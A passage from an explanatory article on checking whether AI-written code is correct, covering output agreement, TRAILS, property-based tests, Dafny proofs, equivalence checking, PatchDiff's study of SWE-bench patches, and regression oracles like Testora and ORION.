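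This method worked well on short functions. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the program it chose was right on 65.8% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 47.0% for a program chosen at random. Grouping programs by their outputs alone, as AlphaCode did, reached 55.1%, so the expected results in the tests were useful even though many were wrong. On hard contest problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, because the model seldom wrote a correct program.

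Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares its system with CodeT, generating up to 500 tests per problem for short functions but at most 100 for longer contest problems, where tests take more compute. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same agreement to discard bad tests. But a team checking one patch has only one program, so every group would contain only that program.

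### Judging the outputs without seeing the code

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) presents a method called TRAILS that needs only one program and no expected results. A model reads the specification, describes three kinds of input the program should handle, and writes inputs of each kind. The program runs on these inputs. The model then receives the specification, one input and the program's output, and judges whether the output is right. It isn't given the code during this step, so it can't follow the code's faulty logic. The program's score is the share of its outputs that the model accepts.

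In one example, Alice and Bob take turns in a coin game, and a program has to name the winner. A model that was given the faulty code accepted "Bob" as the winner for a certain input because the code computed that answer. When given only the rules, the input and the answer "Bob", the model identified that Alice moves first and should win.

The researchers tested three mid-sized open models on programs for contest problems. They measured accuracy with a correlation that is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing. On LiveCodeBench, the models scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when they read the code and between 0.51 and 0.66 with TRAILS. On a harder set, the ranges were 0.19 to 0.33 for reading and 0.25 to 0.43 with TRAILS. TRAILS did better in all six comparisons, but its verdicts on the harder set were still unreliable, and it used 12 to 22 times as many tokens as reading the code.

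These figures use the threshold that worked best overall of the three tested, which required the model to accept at least 80% of the outputs. Tambon and Papadakis chose it after seeing the results, so it may work less well on new programs. The threshold also makes the method more lenient than ordinary tests. With nine inputs, the most that the method keeps, a program could pass even if the model rejected one output. Some leniency is necessary because the model may misjudge outputs, but a fault that affects only a rare input can go undetected.

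TRAILS can also miss bugs that cause crashes. A crash may come from a fault in the code or from an input that the specification doesn't allow. TRAILS assumes that the input is at fault, asks the model to repair it, and discards it if the repairs fail. In one case, TRAILS accepted a program that called itself endlessly whenever its first number was larger than its second, because it had judged the program only on the inputs that worked. It could miss the shop's original bug in the same way. When `total` crashed for a customer who was not in `RATES`, the model might replace that customer with one who was, and every remaining output would be correct.

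## The case for checking properties and proofs

With TRAILS, a model judges a program's outputs one at a time. A team can instead write down once what every correct output must satisfy, and let a computer check each output against it. Such a statement is called a property. The list task needs three:

- the output has no repeats
- the output has the same elements as the input
- the elements are in the order in which they first appear in the input

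Given `[3, 1, 3]`, A and B return `[3, 1]`, while C returns `[1, 3]`. C's output has no repeats and has the right elements, so it fails only the third property. If the team forgot that property, C would pass on every list of numbers.

A and B satisfy all three properties, so it no longer matters that one uses a dictionary and the other a loop. For any list of whole numbers, only one output satisfies all three, because the first two determine its elements and the third their order.

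Most sets of properties are weaker than this and permit some wrong outputs. The front page of Hypothesis, a Python library for checking properties, shows a test for a sorting function. The test requires the output to be in ascending order and to have the same set of elements as the input. A function that turned `[2, 2, 1]` into `[1, 2]` would pass, because sets ignore repeats.

### Property-based testing

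A test that checks a property on many generated inputs is called a property-based test. Here is one for the list task, using Hypothesis:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_unique(xs):
    out = unique(xs)
    assert len(out) == len(set(out))      # no repeats
    assert set(out) == set(xs)            # same elements
    first = [xs.index(x) for x in out]
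    assert first == sorted(first)         # order of first appearance
```

The `@given` line describes the inputs, here lists of whole numbers. Hypothesis first tries any examples the programmer has supplied and any inputs that failed in earlier runs. It then generates new lists, 100 by default, and runs the test on each. If every list satisfies the assertions, the test passes.

When a list fails, Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler versions until it can't find one that still fails. C might first fail on a list of a dozen large numbers, but the simplest list it fails on is `[1, 0]`, which it returns as `[0, 1]`. With only two numbers to look at, a programmer can easily see that the order is wrong.

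Someone writing a property-based test doesn't have to work out the expected output for each input, as they would for an example-based test, but they still have to describe the inputs. That description is part of the specification. This test never generates lists of lists, so it misses the one case where A and B disagree. As in differential testing, invalid inputs cause false alarms, and testing too narrow a range of inputs misses faults.

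### Relations between outputs

Sometimes it is hard to say anything useful about a single output. A metamorphic relation instead links the outputs on two related inputs, as in the rule about sines that inspired Wang and Zhu's rephrased prompts. In the list task, adding an item to the end of the input should leave the start of the result unchanged:

```python
before = unique(xs)
after = unique(xs + [y])
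assert after[:len(before)] == before
```

C fails this check when `xs` is `[1]` and `y` is 0, because its result changes from `[1]` to `[0, 1]`. C passes another reasonable check, that `unique(xs + xs)` equals `unique(xs)`. A function that always returned an empty list would pass both, so a team can't rely on such relations alone.

Property-based tests are most useful for programs that have no single right output. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, had an agent write tests for ten large programs, including two that serve language models to many users at once. In those two, a prompt has no single correct response, but the response shouldn't depend on which other prompts the program is handling. For the job scheduler cronie, the agent could use equivalences stated in the manual, such as that `@weekly` and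 `0 0 * * 0` mean the same schedule.

### Models that write properties

Programmers use property-based tests less than ordinary tests, partly because finding good properties takes time and knowledge. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had Claude Opus 4.1 find properties for 100 Python packages. They chose 30 well-known packages by hand and 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded.

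*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes an agent that read a module's code and documentation, looked for properties explicitly claimed there, and tested them with the Hypothesis library. When a test failed, the agent considered whether the code or the test was at fault, then wrote a bug report or revised the test. When a test passed, it considered whether the test checked anything worthwhile. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that caught every error. Once it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

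One of the bugs was in an Amazon cloud library, in a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should restore the original, but the function kept returning the first chunk. The maintainers accepted a fix.

The agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and found that 56% described valid bugs and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. The other 44% were false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 58%. The false-alarm rate over all reports may be higher, because the sample left out the fifth that Claude had scored lowest. Claude later gave full marks to 21 reports, and 18 of them were valid, so a team could avoid many false alarms by reading only the top-ranked reports.

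Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, excluding the time people spend sorting the reports. In a later round, outside experts needed about an hour per bug. The two researchers also often disagreed before discussing their verdicts, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Naziri and colleagues used the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the Clang compiler. They reported 180 bugs. When the study appeared, maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

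The rejection rate is low because the researchers filtered the results before reporting them. A model discarded failures it classified as false alarms, and a person then reproduced each remaining bug. In a separate, unfiltered sample of 30 failures, only 9 were real faults.

Of the 180 bugs, 156 produced wrong results without a crash, so a tool that looked only for crashes would have missed them. In the ArangoDB database, for example, replacing text in an empty string returned null instead of an empty string. The agent found this by checking the result against Python's replace function.

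Both studies tested existing software. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used properties to check new programs. One model writes a program from a task description. A second role, the tester, reads the same description and writes five properties and 64 inputs. The system discards any property that contradicts the examples supplied with the task, then runs the program. If a property fails, the system gives the first model the shortest failing input and the violated property, and the model tries again, up to five times.

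The main argument is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, it is easier to check that a list is in order than to sort it. On 100 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63%, but its verification was right on 87% before filtering and 93% after. The gap was widest on the hard problems, where it solved 32% and its verification was right on 77% before filtering.

Adding the properties to the programs cut the share that silently gave wrong answers from 25.3% to 12.6%. The share of passing programs didn't change, so the properties don't seem to have rejected correct ones. But about half of the wrong programs still satisfied every property.

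Using a different model as the tester brought no further gain. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 64.4% to 76.5% when it tested its own programs. It rose to 74.9% with Qwen2.5 as the tester and 76.1% with Qwen3. The improvement seems to come from checking properties, whichever model writes them.

### Proving that code meets a specification

A property-based test covers the inputs it generates, while a proof covers every permitted input. Dafny, a programming language, has a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. The line `requires` says what must be true of the input, and `ensures` says what the code guarantees about the output. Here is a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

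```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The verifier checks both paths. On the first, `m` equals `a`, so `m >= a` holds. On the second, `b` is larger than `a` and `m` equals `b`, so `m >= a` holds there too. An automatic theorem prover checks such steps without running the code.

Loops are harder to verify because they can repeat any number of times. The author has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. For example, the earlier argument that versions A and B match after every item relies on the invariant that A's dictionary and B's output hold the same items in the same order. If the invariant is missing or too weak, the verifier may reject correct code.

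When the verifier accepts the code, a team still has to trust the specification, but not the model that wrote the code. The specification for `Max` is too weak, because a function that always returned `a` would also satisfy it.

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes an *equivalence score* to detect such gaps. It requires proof that the code satisfies the specification and that the specification permits no result other than the code's. For the second proof, the verifier tries to show that an arbitrary value satisfying the specification equals the function's output.

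The condition `m >= a` alone doesn't fully specify `Max`. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 2, the value 1 satisfies it, but the function returns 2. Adding `m >= b` would rule out 1 but still permit 100. The specification also needs `m == a || m == b`, which leaves only the larger number.

The same check would show that a team had forgotten the order property in the list task. For `[3, 1, 3]`, the other two properties allow both `[3, 1]` and `[1, 3]`. The team could find this gap without seeing version C.

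But the score is too strict for tasks with several right answers. If a search function may return the position of any matching item, a good specification permits several results and so fails the check. The score also doesn't measure whether the specification matches the request. The program `sorted(set(xs))` would pass with a specification that requires ascending order, even if the user didn't request that order. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which a model translates the specification into plain English and the user confirms it.

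Models can already write a good deal of verified code from formal specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications and reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean (a language for writing proofs).

Zeng and colleagues gave models a harder task, writing both the code and the specification from a plain description of a complex problem. With four attempts per problem, GPT-5 got the equivalence score on 2.65% of their newly created problems, the best result of the three leading commercial models. Many of those solutions were for a simplified version of the problem. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Bursuc and colleagues report that success at a related Dafny task rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

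### Using the old code as the specification

If a change isn't supposed to alter behaviour, the old code can serve as the specification. Checking a program against its own earlier version in this way is called regression verification. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) explains how to turn it into an ordinary verification task. An engineer writes a small program that calls both versions and asserts that their results are equal:

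```python
def check(x):
    assert old(x) == new(x)
```

A verifier then tries to prove that the assertion holds for every `x`. By Rice's theorem this can't always work, but it is often easier than proving a program correct from scratch, because the two versions usually share most of their code. It also doesn't require a separate specification.

This suits refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Models still make mistakes when refactoring. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) examined code that six models refactored and warns of a substantial risk of changed behaviour, even when the model only had to simplify the code.

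Checking proofs also suits translation. *Heimdall* (2026) presents a system that translates eBPF programs, which run inside the core of an operating system, from C to Rust. The system counts a translation as successful only if it can formally prove the two programs equivalent. Most other model-based translators rely on tests or on differential testing with generated inputs, so they can miss a difference that no tested input triggers. *ProofWright* (2025) describes agents that write similar proofs for graphics-chip code generated from PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks.

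A very small translation shows what such a proof can uncover. For Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), an engineer at the security company asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this C function to Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
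```

The two functions differ at the largest number a C `int` can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 on most computers. Adding 1 to it in C is undefined behaviour, so the result might wrap round to a negative number, or the program might crash or do something else. Python returns 2,147,483,648. None of the models' answers contained any mention of the change, and comparing their translations would not have revealed it.

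The Python version may be correct, because the C standard permits any result in this case, including a larger number. But the translation will break any other part of the software that relies on the number wrapping round. An engineer who tried to prove the two functions equivalent would have to deal with this case, either by requiring that `n` is below the maximum or by deciding what should happen at the maximum. Working through the proof would expose a hidden assumption, though only someone who knows the software could say whether it holds.

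Trail of Bits also describes Claude's failed attempt to fix a crash in a plagiarism detector. Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself repeatedly, and rewrote it as a loop that was supposed to do the same job. The crash stopped, but the tool no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in upper and lower case. An equivalence check would have shown that the old and new functions behaved differently, whatever had caused the crash.

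Full equivalence is the wrong requirement for a bug fix, because a fix has to change something. In the shop example, the old code crashes for unknown customers, and every correct patch behaves differently there. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) defines a looser requirement, conditional equivalence. The team chooses a property that marks the behaviour worth keeping, and the new version must match the old one only on inputs where the old one satisfied it:

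```text
if old(x) satisfies the property, then new(x) = old(x)
```

Suppose a patch must give the same result as the original code wherever the original `total` returned a price. Both correct patches meet this requirement because they don't change known customers' totals, but so does the faulty patch, with `RATES.get(customer, 1)`. This kind of check, called conditional equivalence, can show that a fix hasn't broken anything that worked before. To check the fix itself, the team needs another property, such as that unknown customers pay the full price.

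### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to properties and proofs is that the specification may itself be wrong or incomplete. A proof then guarantees the wrong thing, and a team may trust that proof more than a few passing tests. Even experts make such mistakes. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 short programs with specifications written by experts. An earlier review had found faults in five of them, and the equivalence score led the researchers to nine more, for a total of 14. Most of these had a faulty specification, though in some the code was wrong. The researchers managed to repair only eight.

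One reply is that people can review a short property more easily than a long diff. This argument is most convincing for refactoring, where the property is still "the results don't change" even if the diff runs to thousands of lines. It also applies to properties like "joining the chunks restores the dictionary", which a reviewer can understand without knowing how the code works.

The reply is weaker when the specification is as complicated as the code. To check when cronie would run a job, the agent in Naziri and colleagues' study wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual. The test was useful because it showed that a job scheduled for every second day from Sunday could also appear on a Monday. But the agent had in effect become a second author, and a reviewer would have to check its program too.

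A short property can also be wrong. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested whether the `easter` function in a Python date library always returned a Sunday. For some years in the Julian calendar, it didn't. The maintainers said the function was working as intended because the calendars differ, though they agreed that this was confusing. A reviewer who didn't know the library would probably have approved the property.

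Another reply is that a team can test the specification by checking each property against examples with known answers, as He, Chen and colleagues did. The team can also use mutation testing to see whether the specification rejects faulty versions such as C. The equivalence score provides a similar check without requiring anyone to think of the faults first.

These checks are good at finding gaps, but each needs something the team already trusts. The examples need correct answers, and mutation testing needs a correct program. The equivalence score compares the specification with the code, so it can't detect a misunderstanding that both share. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) notes that there was still no automatic safeguard for the quality of model-written properties, so quality depended on careful prompts and on people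 filtering out bad properties.

Some properties are easy to state but hard to check, because the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour. Cronie's manual specifies which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie never reports how it read a line. The agent tested this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote a file with 1,000 settings and added the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting.

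Translating a specification back into English helps reveal misunderstandings, because the user can compare the translation with what they wanted. But the translation may be wrong too. When Zeng and colleagues had Grok 4 translate formal specifications, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 83% of the translations to be faithful.

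## When two patches behave differently, is one of them wrong?

A correct specification can still leave a case open, as the list task does for `[[1], [1]]`. If lists of lists are permitted inputs, version A is wrong to stop with an error, but otherwise neither A nor B is wrong. The two programs disagree either way, so nobody can tell from the disagreement alone whether there is a mistake.

Some tasks permit several right answers even on an ordinary input. Suppose a program has to find the shortest route from a depot to a shop, and the map contains a tie:

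```text
depot → bridge → shop     5 km
depot → tunnel → shop     5 km
```

If one program returns the route over the bridge and another returns the route through the tunnel, their outputs differ but both are right.

The theorem that incoherence is at most twice the error doesn't apply to such tasks, because Valentin and colleagues assume that each task has one correct function. To allow for several right outputs, we can count an output as an error only if the task doesn't permit it, and add a term:

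```text
E = probability that a program's output is not permitted
T = probability that two programs both give permitted outputs,
    but different ones

I ≤ 2E + T,   so   E ≥ (I − T) / 2
```

Two programs can disagree because at least one is wrong, which has probability at most 2E, where E is the chance that a single program is wrong. They can also disagree because both are right in different ways, which has probability T. Suppose a fifth of all maps have two routes tied for best, and each program a model writes is equally likely to choose either one. Two programs then differ on half of those maps, or 10% of all maps. Under the original theorem, E would have to be at least 5%, even though every program is always right. Accounting for T, which is 10% here, lowers that minimum to zero.

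But a team can't measure T just by running the programs, because it would also have to know which outputs the task permits. Comparing programs was appealing because nobody had to know this. For routes, the team can easily fix the problem by checking that each route exists and then comparing only the lengths, but someone has to think of ties first.

Contest problems usually have only one right answer for each input. Ravuri set aside only seven of 219 because they allowed several. GitHub issues leave much more behavior unspecified, because users write them to get one thing fixed and say little about anything else. Even the two correct patches for the shop make `discount` return different values for an unknown customer. The task permits this because it mentioned only the price.

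### How PatchDiff finds differences

Wang and colleagues measured how often patches that pass a benchmark's tests behave differently from the reference patch, and how many of those differences are mistakes. They used 877 such patches, written for SWE-bench Verified by the tools CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

They began by running the projects' other test files, which the benchmark skips. On average, 7.8% of each tool's plausible patches failed a test that the reference patch passed. This figure excludes tests of coding style, such as one for trailing spaces, and tests with unstable results. One failure came from a Django issue about an older format for session data. CodeStory's patch apparently encoded the data in a way that Django's existing decoding function couldn't read. This is clearly a mistake, because the encoder and decoder have to be compatible.

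The researchers then used PatchDiff to look for differences that the developers' tests miss. It works in five steps:

1. It runs the project's tests under both patches and records the chain of calls from each test to any function that a patch changed.
2. It takes the first function in each chain that isn't itself part of the tests, and keeps up to ten of these, preferring those with the shortest chains.
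3. For each of these functions, GPT-4o-mini receives both patches and the surrounding code, and writes ten test files meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other.
4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and has tests that fail under both, the model repairs them to pass under the reference patch, in up to two rounds.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

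The second step matters because developers usually have definite expectations of a function that their own tests call directly, while differences deep inside the code may never affect users.

The last step is fairly lenient. A test that failed at random one time in 20 under both patches would still get through about 46% of the time. But probably few such tests reach this step, because they would first have to pass under one patch and fail under the other by chance in an earlier run.

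PatchDiff found a differentiating test for 260 patches, an average of 29.6% across the three tools. Of these patches, 83% had passed all the developers' tests. The true share of patches that behave differently is probably higher, since PatchDiff used GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even then, and a stronger one might find more differences.

### What the differences consist of

The researchers compared each patch in a sample of 77 of these patches with the reference patch. They broke both patches into the smallest edits that change behaviour, paired the edits that served the same purpose, and looked for the edit that caused the different test results.

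| Source of the difference | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, but differently | 36 | 46.8% |
| The tool's patch makes an extra change | 21 | 27.3% |
| The two patches have no matching edits | 16 | 20.8% |
| The tool's patch lacks a change | 4 | 5.2% |

The tools were much more likely to do too much than too little. In 13 of the 21 patches with an extra change, the tool handled a case that the developers' patch didn't, for example by adding a safety check. Such additions can make the software more robust, but they can also break something or introduce behavior nobody wanted.

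One pair from the top row comes from SymPy, which can turn a formula into a Python function by writing out the code as text. Python reads `(1)` as the number 1, so a tuple (a list that can't change) with a single item needs a comma, as in `(1,)`. SymPy left the comma out. Simplified, the two fixes are:

```python
# Learn-by-interact: add a comma if there is exactly one item
if len(items) == 1:
    text += ","
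return "(" + text + ")"
```

# The developers: always add a comma
return "(" + text + ",)"
```

| Tuple | Learn-by-interact writes | The developers' patch writes |
|---|---|---|
| one item | `(1,)` | `(1,)` |
| two items | `(1, 2)` | `(1, 2,)` |
| no items | `()` | `(,)` |

Both patches fix the reported problem. With two items, they write different text, but Python reads both versions as the same tuple, so a test that ran the resulting function wouldn't report the difference that a text comparison would. With no items, only the reference patch fails, because it writes `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. A team that treated the reference patch as the standard would reject the better patch.

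### Twenty-two wrong, four correct, 51 uncertain

Wang and colleagues then used the issue, the test results and the code to judge whether each of the 77 patches was correct. They found 22 wrong (28.6%) and 4 correct (5.2%). They couldn't decide on the other 51 (66.2%).

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, such as CodeStory's patch, which lets SymPy create points with imaginary coordinates. Six fixed the issue only for some inputs. Three contained an unrelated harmful edit, such as a repeated line that added the same item to a list twice. The last two had plain coding errors, such as a reference to an error type that the code never defined.

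Two of the four correct patches behaved differently from the reference patch because the reference patch included a change unrelated to the issue. The other two behaved differently on a test input for which the software's behaviour is undefined.

One of the 51 uncertain patches is for Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving a figure with Python's `pickle` tool crashed because `pickle` can't store an attribute called `canvas`. CodeStory's patch clears the attribute before saving and leaves it empty after loading, whereas with the developers' patch the canvas is still available. The issue asked only for the crash to stop, and clearing such an attribute is common practice, so the researchers couldn't say whether CodeStory's patch was wrong.

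Of the 26 patches with a verdict, 22 were wrong, but this doesn't establish that differences are signs of mistakes, because those 26 aren't representative. One bad output can prove a patch wrong, whereas a correct patch may stay undecided because the issue doesn't specify which behavior is right. Depending on how many of the 51 uncertain patches are wrong, the share of wrong patches in the sample could be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

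The researchers estimated that 11.0% of plausible patches are wrong by assuming that 28.6% of all the differing patches were wrong and adding the wrong patches that only the developers' tests had caught. According to the abstract, these wrong patches inflate the tools' scores by 6.2 percentage points, but the introduction gives 6.4. The second figure fits better, since 11.0% of the average score of 58.5% is 6.4. If all the uncertain patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 18 points, so the uncertain patches affect the estimate far more than the difference between 6.2 and 6.4.

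The verdicts also depend on the judgment of one of the paper's authors, who consulted a second about unclear cases. Both knew which patch was the developers', and the paper doesn't report how often two people judging separately would agree.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* praises the study for treating "different" and "wrong" as separate findings. According to that audit, a difference is strongest as evidence when the task permits the input and the requirement determines the right behaviour. In the Matplotlib case, the task permits the input, but the requirement doesn't determine what should happen after loading.

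### More tests do not always settle it

More tests may not settle such cases, because whoever writes a test has to choose an expected result even where the issue doesn't specify one. *SWEPatchTest* gives an example from Caddy, a web server, which failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests for the issue that correctly failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch.

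These tests ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accepted a patch that the benchmark labels wrong. They also required an error when `default_bind` was empty, which the official tests don't, so they rejected a patch that the benchmark labels correct. The two sets of tests disagree much as two patches might, and the issue can't show which set is right because it mentions neither the order nor the empty setting.

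On average across the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the patches labelled wrong but accepted only 50% of those labelled correct. Some of the patches labelled correct that it rejected may have faults that the official tests miss. Still, a team that used such tests to sort its patches would probably throw away many good ones.

### Using the old code as a third opinion

The code from before the change can help to narrow a disagreement down. The SymPy patches for points in the plane show how, again with the `evaluate` setting off:

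| Coordinates | Old code | Developers' patch | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | error | point | point |
| *i* and 1 | error | error | point |

Both patches remove the error reported in the issue. In the bottom row, only CodeStory's patch changes the old behaviour, and nobody had asked for that.

A sensible default in this case is that a patch should leave alone whatever the task doesn't mention. This explains why Wang and colleagues could call 11 patches wrong for breaking things that the issues never mentioned. But the default doesn't help with the Matplotlib patch. The old code crashed while saving, so there was no old behaviour after loading to preserve. New features also have no old behaviour to preserve.

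Teams can compare old and new code on any patch, because this doesn't require a second author. *DiffTestGen*, a paper from July 2026, describes a tool that does this for Python projects. It treats the two versions as behaving differently if only one crashes, if both crash with different types of error, or if neither crashes but the outputs differ. The tool finds which public functions lead to the changed code, so that its tests reach that code. It then reports to the model which changed lines no test has run.

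With this information, the tool found a difference in behavior in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four popular libraries. Developers change code mostly because they want it to behave differently, so a tool that reported every difference as a mistake would be wrong most of the time. Many of the changes where it found no difference were refactorings or added type information, which aren't meant to change behavior.

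### Sorting intended differences from accidental ones

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, uses the developers' own words to decide which differences they intended. His tool, Testora, generates tests, runs them on the old and new code, and gives each difference to a model along with the pull request's title, description and discussion. Two changes to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, show the idea:

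| Stated purpose of the change | Old output | New output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| support more types of array | 2.3588 | 2.5285 | accidental |
| improve precision | 3.4076059644443806 | 3.40760596444438 | intended |

Supporting more array types shouldn't change a calculation's result, so the first difference is a bug, which the developers had merged without noticing. The second is the kind of small change that better precision should cause.

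Testora's model answers five questions about each difference:

- Is it noteworthy, or only a matter of wording or formatting?
- Could it be due to randomness?
- Does the test use only public functions?
- Are the inputs legal?
- Does the new output match the developer's intention?

It reports a difference only if all five answers point to an unintended change. The questions about public functions and legal inputs help filter out tests like the one with `[[1], [1]]`, where the software may have no specified behavior.

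Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and found that 139 were intended and 25 were not. Testora's classifier caught 60% of the unintended ones, and 58% of the differences it flagged were unintended. That is about 15 unintended differences caught, 10 missed and 11 false alarms, compared with 139 false alarms if every difference were reported without the classifier.

Unintended changes can also fix bugs. Of the 30 pull requests that Testora correctly flagged for unintended changes, 19 introduced bugs and 11 fixed one. For example, a change meant to speed up grouping in pandas, a data-analysis library, also stopped a crash on columns with missing values. A tool that only compares a change with its stated purpose can't tell an accidental fix from a new bug, so someone still has to know which behaviour is right.

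*DiffTestGen* applied Testora's classifier to the 70 pull requests where only the paper's own tool had found a difference. The classifier flagged seven, and the paper confirmed that five of them had introduced real bugs. It didn't inspect the other 63, so the number of bugs the classifier missed is unknown.

In *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) have a model write down the expected behaviour before it writes any tests. For each changed function, their tool ORION lists what should stay the same and, separately, what should change. In one example, a change to a video downloader was meant to handle dead Vimeo links, and ORION listed that working links should still download as before. A test of a working link passed on the old code and failed on the new, because the new check rejected every link. Testora missed the bug because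 it had tested only dead links.

The researchers tested ORION on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a known bug. These counts follow from the accuracy figures they report:

| Method | Bugs caught (of 77) | False alarms (of 77) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION with DeepSeek V3.2 | 49 | 34 | 0.61 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 | 0.52 |
| Testora with DeepSeek V3.2 | 18 | 16 | 0.32 |

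F1 combines the share of bugs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. ORION has the best F1 score, but it raised an alarm on 44% of the pull requests without a known bug. In ordinary work, far fewer than half of all changes introduce a bug, so at that rate most of its alarms would be false. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend it as an aid that doesn't block merging.

These tools all depend on a good record of what the developer wanted. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) points out that for AI-written changes, this record can include the developer's conversation with the model, the model's plan and the linked tasks, as well as a title and description. A model that infers the developer's intention from these sources shouldn't see the change itself, or it may assume that whatever the code does is what the developer wanted.

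### What would settle the question

None of these studies shows how often a difference between two independently written patches is a mistake. To find out, researchers would need judges who had no part in building the tools, and task descriptions complete enough to judge by. The judges would see the task, an input and the two results, without knowing which came from the developers. They would also need the option to answer that both results are acceptable, that both are wrong, or that the task description is not enough to tell. Several judges should rate each difference separately, and the researchers should report how often the judges agreed and what share of differences remained uncertain.

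Reporting the share of uncertain judgments is easy, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends keeping them in the results. Writing complete task descriptions is much harder. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding models. When a test seemed to require something that the task didn't state, a model wrote a patch that followed the description but differed from the reference patch in that one detail. If the patch failed the tests, it was a concrete example of a possible gap. The researchers then tried to close such gaps, usually by adding the missing requirement to the description without giving away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit.

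The audit also relied on models to judge whether the alternative patch was reasonable, and models can judge this poorly. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require a warning's exact wording, which the task description never gives. Human annotators considered the tests inadequate, but a model accepted them until it received guidance drawn from earlier human judgments. Shen and colleagues also relied on a model to find that, for 32 of their 55 wrong patches, the issue didn't require the tested behaviour.

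People don't always agree either. Fu and colleagues had two researchers check the 77 pull requests without a known bug, and they agreed on 75. But those researchers only had to look for evidence of a bug, and they could use later project history, sometimes a year or more of it. Deciding what a vague issue permits is harder, and a new patch has no later history.

Someone who adds the missing sentence to the description after seeing what each patch does is effectively choosing the winner. It would be fairer to ask whoever requested the change to answer the open question without seeing the patches. For Matplotlib, the question would be whether a figure's canvas should still be available after loading. If the answers showed that most of the 51 uncertain patches were wrong, a team would have good reason to treat every difference as a probable mistake. If most were acceptable, a difference would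 mainly be a reason to ask the user what they want.

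## When two models agree, are they right?

Two patches that behave the same way may both be right or may both contain the same mistake, and comparing them can't show which. A difference in behavior at least gives the team something to investigate.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks and each gets 10 wrong. They make the same mistake on 5 tasks, and each gets another 5 wrong that the other gets right. They therefore disagree on 10 tasks and agree on 90, and 5 of those 90 shared answers (5.6%) are wrong. Either model alone gets 10% wrong, so agreement nearly halves the error rate but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

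The outcome depends on how many mistakes the models share:

| Mistakes by each model | Shared mistakes | Tasks with disagreement | Tasks with agreement | Wrong among those agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 (5.6%) |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

As with incoherence, the number of disagreements alone doesn't show how good the models are. Two models that make only 5 mistakes each, all on different tasks, also disagree on 10 tasks, but every result they agree on is right.

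The general formula, for two models with the same error rate, is:

```text
e = share of tasks that each model gets wrong
s = share of those mistakes that both models make

share wrong among agreed results = e·s / (1 − 2e·(1 − s))
```

With e = 0.1 and s = 0.5, this is 0.05 / 0.9, or 5.6%. The value of s is unknown, and it isn't necessarily small just because the models worked separately. Engineers once assumed it was small for people who worked separately.

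### Programs from separate teams

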